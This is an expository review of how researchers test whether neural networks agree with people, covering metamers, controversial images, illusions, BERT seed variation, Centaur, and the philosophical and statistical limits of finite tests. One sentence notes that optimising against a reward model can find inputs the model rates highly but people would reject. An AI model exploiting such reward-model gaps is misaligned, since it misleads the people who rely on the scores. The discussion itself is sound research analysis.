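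Other networks, like people, mostly failed to recognise metamers generated from the late layers of a standard ResNet-50. Across 219 layers of image networks, people and other networks largely recognised the same metamers. Much of what a network ignores is therefore peculiar to that network. Networks of different designs had made very similar errors on the pictures tested in 2020, but that agreement did not extend to images built around what one network ignores.

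Perhaps each person has such peculiarities too, in which case the peculiarities would not distinguish networks from brains. Feather and colleagues cannot rule this out, because testing it with their method would require access to a person's brain activity and connections. They reply that changes to training and architecture greatly reduced the peculiarities in networks, so recognition does not require them. People could therefore lack them, but this does not show that they do. Researchers can study human metamers through behaviour instead. *Generating metamers of human scene understanding* (2026) counts a generated scene as a metamer if someone who has seen the original judges the new one to be the same. *MAME* uses people's responses to guide the search for metamers.

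The search method also affects which images researchers find. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) looked for images that a network treats as equivalent to an original, but did so without using the network's gradients (which show how each pixel affects its activity). The resulting images were further from the original than metamers were, yet for the late layers of standard networks, other networks recognised them far better than they recognised metamers. Metamers are therefore not a representative sample of everything a network ignores, though they still show that it ignores some things people don't.

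Passing the metamer test proves little, because a model can pass without being able to recognise anything. Feather and colleagues give the example of a model that copies its input. Its metamers would all be identical to the original, so people would recognise every one.

### Whether such strange inputs matter

People don't encounter these images outside experiments, so a model that agreed with them on every picture they are likely to see might be human-like enough, even if it responded differently to noise. People's responses to these images may also be artificial. In pilot runs of the photograph experiment, some participants reported no object in any unnatural image. Golan and colleagues therefore told participants that every image contained hints of at least one category, and offered a bonus for detecting objects that were hard to recognise. The ratings show what people report when they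 are looking for an object, which may differ from what they would see unprompted.

Unfamiliar inputs reveal how a model generalises, because it has to share people's inductive bias to keep agreeing with them. People's ratings of the controversial images were not arbitrary, since participants' ratings predicted one another better than the models predicted them. Sentence pairs taken from Reddit also distinguished between the models, even though people had written every sentence.

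This reply is convincing against the claim that a model shares people's decision rule, because a decision rule covers strange inputs as well as ordinary ones. But it does not show that a model that fails on noise will also fail on, say, photographs from an unfamiliar country. ABS did best on the digits overall but relatively badly on ordinary ones, so results for strange inputs are no substitute for results on other inputs. For someone deploying a model, it matters which unfamiliar inputs the model will receive. Training another system to earn high scores from a reward model is itself a search for inputs that the reward model rates highly, and it may find some that people would reject.

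### Psychological effects as tests

Experimental psychology offers stimuli that are unusual but still meaningful to people. Biscione, Montero and colleagues (2026) present MindSet: Vision, a toolbox with pictures from 30 psychological experiments and code for generating more. Its makers include Bowers and Dujmović, who criticised brain benchmarks and RSA. Each experiment changes one property of the pictures to test a hypothesis about human vision, whereas in most benchmarks many properties vary together.

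Illusions are especially useful because people make a predictable error, so a very accurate model can still fail to match them. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, a line looks longer if the fins at its ends point outwards than if they point inwards. To test a network, researchers train a small decoder to estimate the length of a line from the network's activity, using pictures with the parts scrambled. They then show the network the illusion and check whether the decoder overestimates the line with outward fins. The toolbox also supports two simpler tests. One measures how similar a network's activity is for two pictures, and the other checks whether the network can classify altered pictures.

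Biscione and colleagues tried nine of the experiments on 15 networks, most of which score highly on Brain-Score. The networks behaved as if they filled in the hidden part of a partly covered shape, as people do. They were also more sensitive to differences that remain when the viewpoint changes, such as whether a line is straight or curved, than to differences in degree. Most showed the Jastrow illusion, in which the lower of two identical arcs looks longer, though some estimates were about ten times the true size. They consistently failed to show the Müller-Lyer illusion and lacked people's sensitivity to how the parts of an object are arranged. On altered drawings that people recognise more than 90% of the time, the networks were far less accurate than people, even when an answer counted as correct if the right label was among a network's top five guesses.

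These results come from whichever layer of each network showed the largest difference between conditions, and choosing layers this way tends to exaggerate effects. Some of the matches with people did not hold in a more detailed analysis. The toolbox includes no human data, partly because its makers fear that researchers would compete to fit one dataset instead of designing new experiments. Researchers can therefore use it to test whether a network shows an effect, but not how closely the size of that effect matches the human one.

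Athreya and Malladi took their human data from published studies. They tested 45 models, including 23 closed ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on four tasks related to Gestalt psychology, which studies how people organise what they see into wholes. The models had to name 80 silhouettes, pick the odd one out of three colours, pick the odd one out of three objects, and count the differently coloured groups of points in a chart.

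The first measure was how often a model gave the answer people typically gave. The second, used only for the silhouettes, was κ. The third was how counting accuracy changed with the number of colours, since people can distinguish only about 6 to 12 groups by colour.

| | Silhouettes: accuracy | Silhouettes: κ | Colours: agreement with people | Counting: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 0.489 | – | – |
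| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 0.589 | 54% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78% | 0.536 | 45% | 58% |
| CLIP | 75% | 0.453 | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79% | 0.389 | 53% | 45% |
| SigLIP | 84% | 0.365 | 52% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83% | 0.319 | 71% | 70% |

On the silhouettes, 34 of the 45 models were more accurate than people, but only four, all closed models, reached the human ceiling for κ. Newer versions were not always closer to people. Performance on one task was also a poor guide to performance on the others. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 had one of the lower values of κ but matched people's colour choices much better than Claude Opus 4.6 did. No family of models showed the human limit in counting.

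With only 80 silhouettes, the intervals around κ are wide, so the order of the leading models is uncertain. Athreya and Malladi use the silhouettes to test the Gestalt principle of closure, the tendency to complete an incomplete shape, but a filled silhouette already has a complete outline. The silhouettes have also been public for years, so some of the models may have seen them in training.

### One disagreement and a failed search

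One clear disagreement refutes the claim that a model and people share a decision rule. It has to be clear because people make slips and differ from one another. In one example, all ten participants rejected GPT-2's choice, which would happen in only one of 1,024 pairs on average if they had all guessed. But the experimenters picked this example from hundreds of pairs, so the safest check would be to show it to new participants. Even a confirmed disagreement doesn't show how often the model and people differ, or why.

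A search that finds no disagreement is much weaker evidence. In the digit experiment, some combinations of models and digits yielded no sufficiently controversial image, even though the experimenters restarted from new noise up to five times. The two models might really have drawn the same boundary between those digits, or the search might have got stuck. Starting from noise helps to reveal when a model's gradients send the search in the wrong direction, because the noise then never turns into an image that the model confidently labels as the target digit. If the search had started from a real digit, the model's label would have stayed the same and the model might have looked robust. Even a search that runs properly covers only some of the possible images, so it can miss disagreements.

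## Whether agreement on tested cases carries over to new ones

Researchers can't test a model on every case, but they can measure how far it agrees with people on one set of cases, then check whether the agreement continues on a second set they held back. What they learn depends on how different the two sets are. If a model agrees with people on a hundred photographs of dogs, it will very probably agree with them on another hundred from the same collection. It is less certain to agree with them on photographs of dogs in thick fog. On a different kind of task, such as choosing between bets, it may behave very differently from people even if it recognises dogs as they do.

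### From mild to severe distortion

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, compared models with people at different levels of difficulty, using 14 of the 17 experiments in model-vs-human. The strength settings in those experiments are not comparable, since nobody can say how much blur equals a given amount of noise, so the researchers ordered the distortions by how much harder each one made the task for people.

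For each distortion at each strength, they converted the participants' accuracy a to a logit, ln(a / (1 − a)), which spreads out values close to 100%. The difficulty score is

(average logit on distorted pictures − average logit on undistorted pictures) / s,

where s is the standard deviation of the logits on undistorted pictures. The average logit on undistorted pictures was about 2.14, which corresponds to an accuracy of 89%, and s was about 0.28. A distortion that lowers accuracy to 75% (a logit of 1.10) therefore scores −3.7, and one that lowers it to 50% scores −7.6.

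A clustering algorithm sorted the scores into four groups. Pictures in the first were barely harder than undistorted ones, and people could only guess at those in the last. Xu and colleagues compared 31 models on the two middle groups, which they call near-OOD and far-OOD. For each model, they averaged κ and misclassification agreement with people, then divided by the same average between people.

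With the milder distortions, vision-language models and convolutional networks agreed with people more than vision transformers did, but with the more severe ones, convolutional networks agreed with people least. (The paper's introduction reverses the order of convolutional networks and transformers, but its abstract and results both give this one.) On heavily blurred or noisy pictures, the κ between convolutional networks and people was close to zero. A researcher who tested only mild distortions would have judged convolutional networks more human-like than transformers, which is wrong for severe distortions.

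Xu and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks rely on texture, which still indicates the same object as shape does when a picture is mildly distorted. Severe distortion destroys the fine texture, and the networks' responses then differ from people's. If they are right, the networks' agreement with people on mildly distorted pictures was superficial.

Accuracy may also explain part of the reversal, because the distortions in each group are matched by difficulty for people, not for models, and unequal accuracy limits κ. If people get half of some severely distorted pictures right and a network gets 10%, κ cannot exceed 0.2. If people get 80% of some mildly distorted pictures right and a transformer gets 92%, κ cannot exceed 0.52. Xu and colleagues remark that the transformers were often at least as accurate as the other models. But accuracy probably doesn't explain the whole reversal,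 because convolutional networks also had very low misclassification agreement on the severe distortions, and that measure uses only pictures that both observers got wrong.

The comparison is weaker evidence about architecture, because the convolutional networks and most of the transformers had trained on ImageNet, whereas the vision-language models had learned from captioned pictures. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of architecture from that of training. Also, one of the nine models labelled "transformers", EfficientNet, is a convolutional network. The vision-language models with convolutional image encoders agreed with people more on mild distortions than on severe ones, so learning from captions did not remove the pattern entirely.

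Whatever its cause, the change in ranking is a reason for caution about assuming that agreement carries over to new cases, because these new cases were similar to the old ones. Both groups contained the same 16 object categories and largely the same types of distortion, though the distortions were stronger in the new cases. The vision-language models stayed at the top but remained well below the human ceiling.

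### From one training run to another

Two copies of the same model can also generalise differently. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned Google's language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 runs started from the same pretrained BERT and used the same examples, differing only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top.

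Every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new sentence pairs from the same collection as the training data. On average, two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of these pairs. At these accuracies, that level of agreement implies a κ of at least 0.74.

McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to detect models that rely on shortcuts. In the pairs below, the second sentence contains only words from the first but does not follow from it. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

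| First sentence | Second sentence | Worst run | Average | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. | The banker called the tourists. | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents saw the tourists. | 12% | 45% | 72% |
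| The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0% | 1% | 4% |

People find such pairs easy. The worst run concluded every time that if the doctor visited the lawyer, the lawyer had visited the doctor.

Comparing the runs with people on ordinary sentences could not have revealed much about how differently the runs handle pairs that swap doctor and lawyer. If two runs give the same label to 93% of the ordinary pairs, their rates of agreement with any one person can differ by at most 7 percentage points. But on the swapped pairs, someone who always answers correctly agrees with the best run 66% of the time and with the worst run never.

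Unlike the other rows of the table, the last row shows all 100 runs failing in the same way. So when separately trained copies of a model agree with each other, that is no evidence that they agree with people.

McCoy and colleagues contrast the runs with children, who hear very different sentences and still arrive at similar grammars. They attribute the variation to BERT's weak inductive bias, which favours none of many possible solutions, so the one a run reaches depends on chance. Later work fits this explanation. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that the 100 runs form two groups, one that makes some use of syntax and one that treats a sentence almost as an unordered bag of words. The two groups lie in separate basins of the loss landscape, so a path between them passes through parameter settings that fit the training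 data worse.

Picking the run with the best ordinary score is unlikely to help. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports the results of fine-tuning BERT 1,000 times on another language task. The 15% of runs that did best on one set of examples beat the average on a second set of the same kind by only 0.09 percentage points. Longer training may help more. McCoy and colleagues made three passes through the training data, and *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) reports that more than ten passes significantly improve scores on HANS. So the figures in the table partly reflect a short training schedule.

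BERT is old and small, but Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found a similar split more recently in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They trained small transformers from scratch to turn statements into questions, such as "The dog will bark" into "Will the dog bark?" A model could learn to move either the first auxiliary verb in the sentence or the auxiliary of the main clause, and every question in the training data fitted both rules. The rules give different questions for a sentence like "The dog that can swim will bark". Moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Will the dog that can swim bark?", which is what English speakers ask, while moving the first auxiliary gives "Can the dog that swim will bark?"

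Zhao and colleagues trained 80 copies of each model and tested them on sentences where the rules give different answers. Most six-layer copies scored 100%, but some scored 0%. Most three-layer copies scored around 70%, so they followed neither rule consistently. The larger models were more systematic, but they did not all follow the same rule. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), which uses the same task, also found that outcomes varied between copies when the training data supported competing rules.

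Some evidence suggests that scale reduces the variation. Zhao and colleagues reset the top layer of two Qwen2.5 language models and retrained each 80 times on a mixture of news and exam questions. Copies of the smaller model, with 0.5 billion parameters, fell into two clusters, one of which failed to answer in the required multiple-choice format. All copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model learned the format. But learning an answer format is weak evidence of how the copies would generalise a rule.

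Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that separately trained language models give to the next word. Larger models became more similar again late in training, while smaller ones never did. *PolyPythias* (2025) reports that, apart from a few outliers, training followed a highly consistent course across 50 language models, ten at each of five sizes up to 410 million parameters.

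These two results are reassuring only about typical behaviour, and the BERT runs also looked consistent on typical sentences. An average over ordinary text gives little weight to rare constructions, and Fehlauer and colleagues found less convergence on infrequent words than on frequent ones. Training a hundred copies of a current frontier model would be very expensive, so it is hard to say how much they would differ.

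### From one unfamiliar test to another

An unfamiliar test such as HANS may reveal differences that ordinary tests miss, but a model that does well on HANS may not do well on the next unfamiliar test. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, using two families of language models, OPT and OLMo2, in sizes up to 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on one of two collections of sentence pairs and tested it on seven others, including HANS.

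Models that do well on familiar sentences tend to do well on unfamiliar ones too. Boglioni and colleagues examined whether scores on different unfamiliar tests are related beyond this tendency. They tested each model repeatedly during fine-tuning. At each point, they predicted its score on every unfamiliar test from its score on familiar sentences, and recorded how far the actual score was above or below the prediction. For example, a model might score 5 points more than predicted on HANS and 2 points less on another test. They then measured how these differences correlated from one test to another.

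The correlations between tests followed no general pattern. Two tests could have a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and correlations were no stronger in larger models. Raw scores also varied widely. The largest OPT model got 86.0% right on one unfamiliar test and 49.7% on another, where guessing would give 50%.

Even so, unfamiliar tests may still be useful predictors. Boglioni and colleagues removed the part of the relationship between test scores that ordinary accuracy explains, which somebody choosing between models would want to keep. They also tracked how single models' scores changed during training, which may reveal little about lasting differences between models. But they do show that success on one unfamiliar test can be a poor reason to expect success on another. Their scores measure accuracy rather than agreement with people, but the two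 are nearly the same on sentences that people find easy.

### Training on human judgements and monkey recordings

Several groups have directly tested whether making a model more human-like in one respect makes it more human-like in others, which comparing existing models cannot show. They trained models on human judgements or brain recordings and then gave them a different task.

In *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023), Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues took already trained vision networks and fitted a linear transformation to make each network's representations match people's odd-one-out choices more closely. The transformation, gLocal, is meant to change the overall arrangement of the representations, for instance by moving animals further from vehicles, while leaving each picture's nearest neighbours much as they were.

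One test was anomaly detection, in which a system that has seen only normal pictures, such as photographs of ships, must detect pictures that don't belong. It compares each new picture's representation with the most similar ones it has stored, and flags the picture if even those are too far away. The transformation substantially improved detection on all the datasets for almost every network trained on both pictures and text. It did not help networks trained on ImageNet, either at anomaly detection or at learning new categories from a few examples. A linear transformation can only reweight and recombine what a network already represents, so perhaps the ImageNet networks did not represent the necessary distinctions.

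These gains suggest that the way people organise objects is useful, but they are gains in accuracy and not in agreement with people.

Muttenthaler, Klaus Greff and colleagues later came closer to measuring agreement on new cases in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025). They trained a teacher network to imitate people's odd-one-out choices, had it judge many more pictures than people could, and fine-tuned other networks on its judgements. The fine-tuned networks agreed better with people on a new set of similarity judgements, which ranged from broad distinctions between kinds of object to fine ones within a kind. This is good evidence that agreement transfers to other pictures and levels of detail, though people were still judging similarity. The networks also got better at learning from few examples and at handling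 out-of-distribution pictures, but those tests again measured accuracy rather than agreement.

In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (2023), Ilia Sucholutsky and Thomas Griffiths compared several hundred existing vision models, without training any to be human-like. They found a U-shaped relationship between how closely a model's representations matched people's and how well it learned from few examples. Models with very similar or very dissimilar representations learned well, and those in between did worse. They conclude that human-like representations are often sufficient for learning from few examples but not necessary. A model's success at such tasks is therefore poor evidence that its representations are human-like.

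Joel Dapello and colleagues (2022) recorded from neurons in the IT area of monkeys' brains and fine-tuned networks to make their late layers more like IT, while preserving their ability to recognise objects. The more IT-like networks made errors more like people's and were harder to fool with adversarial changes. The networks had not been trained on human errors, so similarity to the brain had carried over to similarity in behaviour. The gains extended to pictures in a different style, but not to object categories missing from the training recordings.

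Networks that are more like the brain may also resist adversarial changes, but making a network resistant does not seem to make it more like the brain. The nine resistant networks that Qian and colleagues compared with monkeys differed from ordinary networks but were no more similar to the monkeys. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) draws a similar conclusion about how people sort objects into categories.

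### Centaur and its critics

Marcel Binz and colleagues tested their model Centaur on a wider range of new cases than any of these studies did. As they describe in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), they wrote out each of 160 psychology experiments as text and fine-tuned Llama, a language model from Meta, to predict the participants' choices. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026), which disputes that such models are general across domains, describes the procedure as a loop. The model receives a text that begins with the instructions and produces a choice, which is added to the text before the model produces the next one. But when Binz and colleagues scored Centaur's predictions, the text contained the participant's actual choices up to that point.

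They held back cases of four kinds:

| What was new | Example | Closest match in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| The participants | Other people doing the same experiments | The same experiments |
| The cover story | A game about flying carpets | The same game about spaceships |
| The structure of the task | Choosing between three uncertain rewards | Choosing between two |
| The domain | Logic problems | Other kinds of reasoning problem |

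Besides usually beating specialised psychological models, Centaur predicted people's choices better than Llama did without the fine-tuning.

Centaur had already been trained on the responses of thousands of other people to the same instructions, so the new participants were not a new kind of case. The flying carpets and the third option were variations on familiar tasks. Many people repeat a choice that has just been rewarded, and a model that has learned this can apply it whether the rewards come from spaceships or carpets. Success on these variations is still informative, because a model that had memorised the wording would have failed.

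The logic problems are the most plausibly new tasks, but they were new only relative to the fine-tuning data. Llama had already been trained on a vast amount of text, which surely included logic puzzles and people's attempts to solve them. Comparing Centaur with Llama controls for this, but Centaur may still have mainly learned how often people make mistakes.

The scoring method makes this a serious concern. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. Suppose people get 70% of some two-choice problems right. A model that always gives the right answer a probability of 99% has an average penalty of 1.39. One that always gives it 70% has an average penalty of 0.61, even though its predictions don't distinguish the problems people find hard from those they find easy. The lesson that people are often wrong would carry over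 to almost any new domain. An item-by-item measure such as κ would help show whether Centaur had learned more than that.

Wei Liu and Nai Ding (2025) tested how far Centaur's predictions depend on the instructions. They deleted the instructions in one version. In a second, they also deleted the description of what happened on each trial, leaving little except the choices. In a third, they replaced the instructions with an order always to answer "J". Centaur predicted the recorded choices best with the original text. It still outperformed the specialised psychological models when the instructions were missing or misleading, and it did so on some tasks when both the instructions and the trial descriptions were missing. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur has not properly understood the instructions and relies on statistical patterns in the answers.

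The misleading instruction is weaker evidence against Centaur than it looks. The people whose choices Centaur had to predict never received that instruction, and the text showed their earlier choices, many of which were not "J". Anyone predicting the next choice would sensibly ignore an instruction that the participant was plainly not following. A fairer test would give people the instruction too, or give Centaur no earlier choices. The version with almost everything deleted is stronger evidence, because it shows that the sequence of choices alone can be enough to beat a specialised model. A high score therefore does not establish that Centaur responds to the task as people do.

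Other critics object to drawing any conclusions about the mind from prediction. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is on the way to being a unified model of behaviour but not of cognition, because it proposes no mechanism, and that it would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, human or not. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accuses Centaur's makers of failing to defend their assumption of functionalism, roughly the view that what matters about a mind is what it does and not what it is made of.

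Someone who only wants to predict people's choices can accept all of this, because a shared decision rule is enough for that purpose. But the point about statistical regularity still matters to them. If Centaur predicts people well because it can fit almost anything, its success on 160 experiments reflects the data it was trained on, and there is no particular reason to expect the same success beyond those data.

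People can usually repeat back only about seven digits after hearing them once. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues (2025) found that Centaur repeated strings many times longer without a mistake. People forget strings of that length without being trained on them, which weakens the defence Centaur's developers could offer, that they never trained it on such long strings.

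## What a finite test can guarantee about unseen cases

Agreement with people sometimes carries over to new cases and sometimes does not. It is natural to look for a better test, but no score can settle the matter by itself. The argument is short:

1. Researchers compute a score from responses to the stimuli they tested.
2. Two systems can respond identically to those stimuli and differently to others.
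3. Both systems then get the same score, so the score cannot show which of them a given model is.

Suppose a network labels 1,000 photographs exactly as people do. One of its units responds only to a bright purple border, which none of the photographs has. The unit's outgoing connections have a weight of zero, so it never affects the label. A second network is identical except that these connections are strong, so it labels any picture with a purple border "teapot".

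On the 1,000 photographs, the twins give the same labels, so κ and misclassification agreement are the same for both. Their units also have the same activity, so RSA, CKA and Procrustes distance cannot distinguish them either. Neural predictivity is the same for both too, because the held-out pictures it uses are among the 1,000. The same was true of the linear networks with a silent third input. The human data are also limited, because the brain recordings contain no response to a purple border.

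The argument limits only what a high score can establish. One confirmed disagreement still refutes the claim that a model shares people's decision rule. The argument also doesn't show that the twin is likely to exist or that it would be undetectable. Anyone who inspected its weights might find the strong connections, but the scores don't depend on those weights.

### Grue, quus and a machine that looks up its answers

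Philosophers made versions of this argument long before anyone compared networks with people. Nelson Goodman's is about emeralds. A thousand green emeralds seem to support the conclusion that all emeralds are green. Goodman invented the word "grue", and *Goodman's new riddle of induction* defines an object as grue if it is green and somebody has observed it before now, or if it is blue and nobody has. The thousand emeralds are all grue as well as green, but if all emeralds are grue, the next one will be blue. So a generalisation does not always gain support from its instances. Similarly, every successful test of a model fits both the claim that it agrees with people and the claim that it agrees with them only on the pictures tested so far.

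Whether the "green" or the "grue" hypothesis looks simpler depends on the language one starts from. The definition of "grue" mentions a time, but someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue if observed before now, otherwise green) would have to mention a time to define "green". Something similar holds for networks, since the one that sorted stars from moons by location easily learned a rule that people would not have chosen. Goodman's own solution was that people rightly prefer words that have long been used in predictions. That may explain why people agree with one another about emeralds, but networks don't share that history.

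Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, describes an example from Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein. Somebody who has never added numbers as large as 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person always meant "quus", a function that gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Kripke takes this seriously because the person's past use supplied only finitely many examples of the function (quoted in Sider, *Kripke on Wittgenstein*).

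Kripke thus raises the problem for people too, since finite evidence leaves open both the model's decision rule and the human rule it is supposed to match. His sceptic goes further and, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, attacks the view that facts about what a speaker meant in the past determine the correct use of her words in future. This stronger conclusion does not carry over to tests of models, because Kripke asks which answer would be correct, whereas a researcher wants to know which answer the model will give. The researcher can find that out for 68 + 57 by typing it in, but there are too many sums to try them all.

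In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block imagines a machine that holds typed conversations of up to an hour and would pass on every case. People can type only finitely many strings of sentences in that time, so programmers could in principle list all the strings in which one party's replies are sensible. The machine finds the listed strings that begin with the conversation so far, picks one at random and types the next sentence in that string. It can reply sensibly to anything, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", since the programmers did all the thinking. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it.

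*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. Whoever is right about intelligence, Block's example shows, as Goodman's and Kripke's do not, that two systems can agree on every output and still use different strategies, as quicksort and mergesort do.

Block's machine is impractical, but his argument requires only that it be logically possible. A rough count in his paper gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than there are particles in the universe. A list of answers to a finite test is much easier to make. The labels for 1,000 photographs fit in a small file, and a model whose training data included a public benchmark may have memorised some of its labels. However, a system of ordinary size that replies sensibly to a huge variety of new remarks cannot be looking up whole conversations, so it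 must be generalising somehow, though not necessarily as people do.

### Underspecified training

The twin with the purple border, grue and quus are all contrived, but D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, give reasons to think that ordinary training could produce something like them. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. Such models may behave very differently in use, though developers often treat them as interchangeable. For example, the 100 BERT runs agreed on ordinary sentences but disagreed about the doctor and the lawyer.

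D'Amour and colleagues also illustrate the problem with a simple model of an epidemic. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a daily rate of about β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and D is the number of days an infection lasts. A growth rate of 0.1 could therefore come from a β of 0.3 and a D of 5, or from a β of 0.2 and a D of 10. Both versions predict held-out days from the same early period equally well, but the share of the population infected at once peaks at about 6% with the shorter infections and about 15% with the longer ones.

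More records from the early weeks would do little to distinguish the two versions, whereas finding out how long an infection lasts would do so at once. That requires examining patients instead of counting cases.

### What a random sample adds

Statistics can support a guarantee about how often a model disagrees with people, as opposed to whether it ever does. Suppose each case has one answer that people agree on, and researchers draw n cases at random from a large collection. If the model disagrees with people on a share p of the collection, the probability that the sample contains no disagreement is

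(1 − p)ⁿ.

If the disagreement rate in a collection is 0.3%, a random sample of 1,000 cases has about a 5% chance of containing no disagreements. Researchers who find none in such a sample can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate in the collection is below about 0.3%. A single disagreement would raise that limit to about 0.47%. For a sample of n cases with no disagreements, the limit is roughly 3/n.

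This goes some way towards answering Goodman. A grue-like model would have to agree with people on the cases researchers draw and disagree on others, which it could do only by luck if its developers finished it before the draw. A model that disagreed on 10% of the collection would have less than one chance in 10⁴⁵ of agreeing on all of 1,000 random cases. This protection disappears if the test cases were in the training data, and it weakens if researchers try many models on the same cases and report one with a perfect record. With 100 models, the upper limit on the disagreement rate rises from 0.3% to about 0.76%.

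The guarantee covers only the collection that researchers sampled. Suppose 0.1% of its photographs show thick fog, and the model disagrees with people on all of these and on nothing else. A sample of 1,000 photographs has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of including none of them, in which case the model agrees with people on the whole sample. The guarantee still holds, because the model disagrees on only 0.1% of the collection. But if the model is used at a harbour where 20% of photographs show thick fog, it will disagree with people on 20% of the harbour's photographs.

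Enlarging a random sample improves coverage of rare conditions only slowly. If about one photograph in 1,000 shows fog, a random sample needs about 3,000 photographs to have a 95% chance of including at least one with fog. To show with 95% confidence that the disagreement rate within fog is below 0.3%, researchers would need 1,000 foggy photographs without a disagreement, which would require a random sample of about a million. Collecting foggy photographs separately would take far less work, but researchers would first have to think of testing fog.

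### Assumptions that would license more

Researchers can extend the guarantee if they know how much the cases in use will differ from those in the test. If no kind of case is more than ten times as common in use as in the collection, the limit on the disagreement rate rises tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%. At the harbour, fog is 200 times as common, so the limit is 60%, which is valid but too high to be useful.

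Another calculation adds to the 0.3% the share of cases that would have to change to turn one mix into the other. If only the amount of fog differs, that share is 19.9%, so disagreement at the harbour cannot exceed 0.3% + 19.9%, or 20.2%. For inputs missing from the collection, multiplying gives no limit, and adding counts every one of them as a possible disagreement. Both calculations also require information about the place where the model will be used, which no test of the model can supply.

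Restricting the possible decision rules can be more powerful. Suppose we know that a speaker's function has the form ax + by, for some fixed a and b. If the speaker answers 3 for both 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, then a and b must both be 1, and the answer for 68 + 57 will be 125. Quus does not have this form, so the assumption excluded it before the speaker answered anything.

Researchers can rarely make assumptions this strong about networks. An architecture excludes some rules, such as the location rule that a convolutional network could not learn, but large networks can still represent a vast range of others. Training makes some of these more likely but does not exclude the rest. To conclude that a model will agree with people, researchers would also need the human decision rule to belong to the restricted class.

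Knowing the mechanism can show where agreement will end. Block describes a man called Jones who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. His games look brilliant, and watching more of them would only strengthen that impression. Someone who knows his method can predict that he will no longer play this well once one grandmaster leaves. For a network, the explanation would have to cover parts that were inactive during the test, such as the unit for purple borders. Researchers would also need a comparable explanation of how people do the task, at least on the new cases, and nobody has a complete one for how people recognise photographs.

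### From matching outputs to matching representations

Identifiability theory studies when a system's outputs determine what is inside it. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, apply it to models that convert an input x into M numbers, f(x), and hold another M numbers, g(y), for each possible output y. The model gives y a probability proportional to

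e^(f(x)·g(y)),

where the dot product is high if the two sets of numbers match. Many language models and image classifiers end with a step like this.

If two such models give every output the same probability for every input, then an invertible linear map converts one model's f(x) into the other's. This theorem, from earlier work, requires *diversity*, meaning that the f(x) and the g(y) must each vary in all M directions. This condition is easy to satisfy in a language model such as GPT-2, which chooses among about 50,000 word fragments and has far fewer dimensions.

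The theorem assumes that two models give exactly the same probabilities on every input, which no finite test can establish. Nielsen and colleagues show that near agreement does not guarantee similar representations. They measure the difference in outputs by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 if two sets of probabilities are identical. They constructed pairs of models that favour the same answers but arrange the classes differently. For example, one model might place cats next to dogs, while the other places cats next to ships. When they scaled up g(y), both models became more confident and the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The average correlation between the representations, after the best linear matching, never rose above 0.001.

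This can happen because KL divergence gives little weight to answers to which both models assign very low probability. Two models may each give "cat" a probability of 99.99%, while one gives most of the remaining 0.01% to "dog" and the other to "ship".

Nielsen and colleagues found a similar rearrangement in two classifiers with the same design, trained separately on CIFAR-10. One placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other placed them between cars and horses. Their losses on test pictures were almost equal, at 1.19 and 1.18, but the correlation between their representations was only 0.55. This is good evidence that equal performance does not imply similar representations, but it doesn't show whether nearly identical outputs do, because the divergence between the classifiers was about 1.1, higher than for any of the constructed pairs. The classifiers also had only two dimensions for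 arranging ten classes, far fewer than usual.

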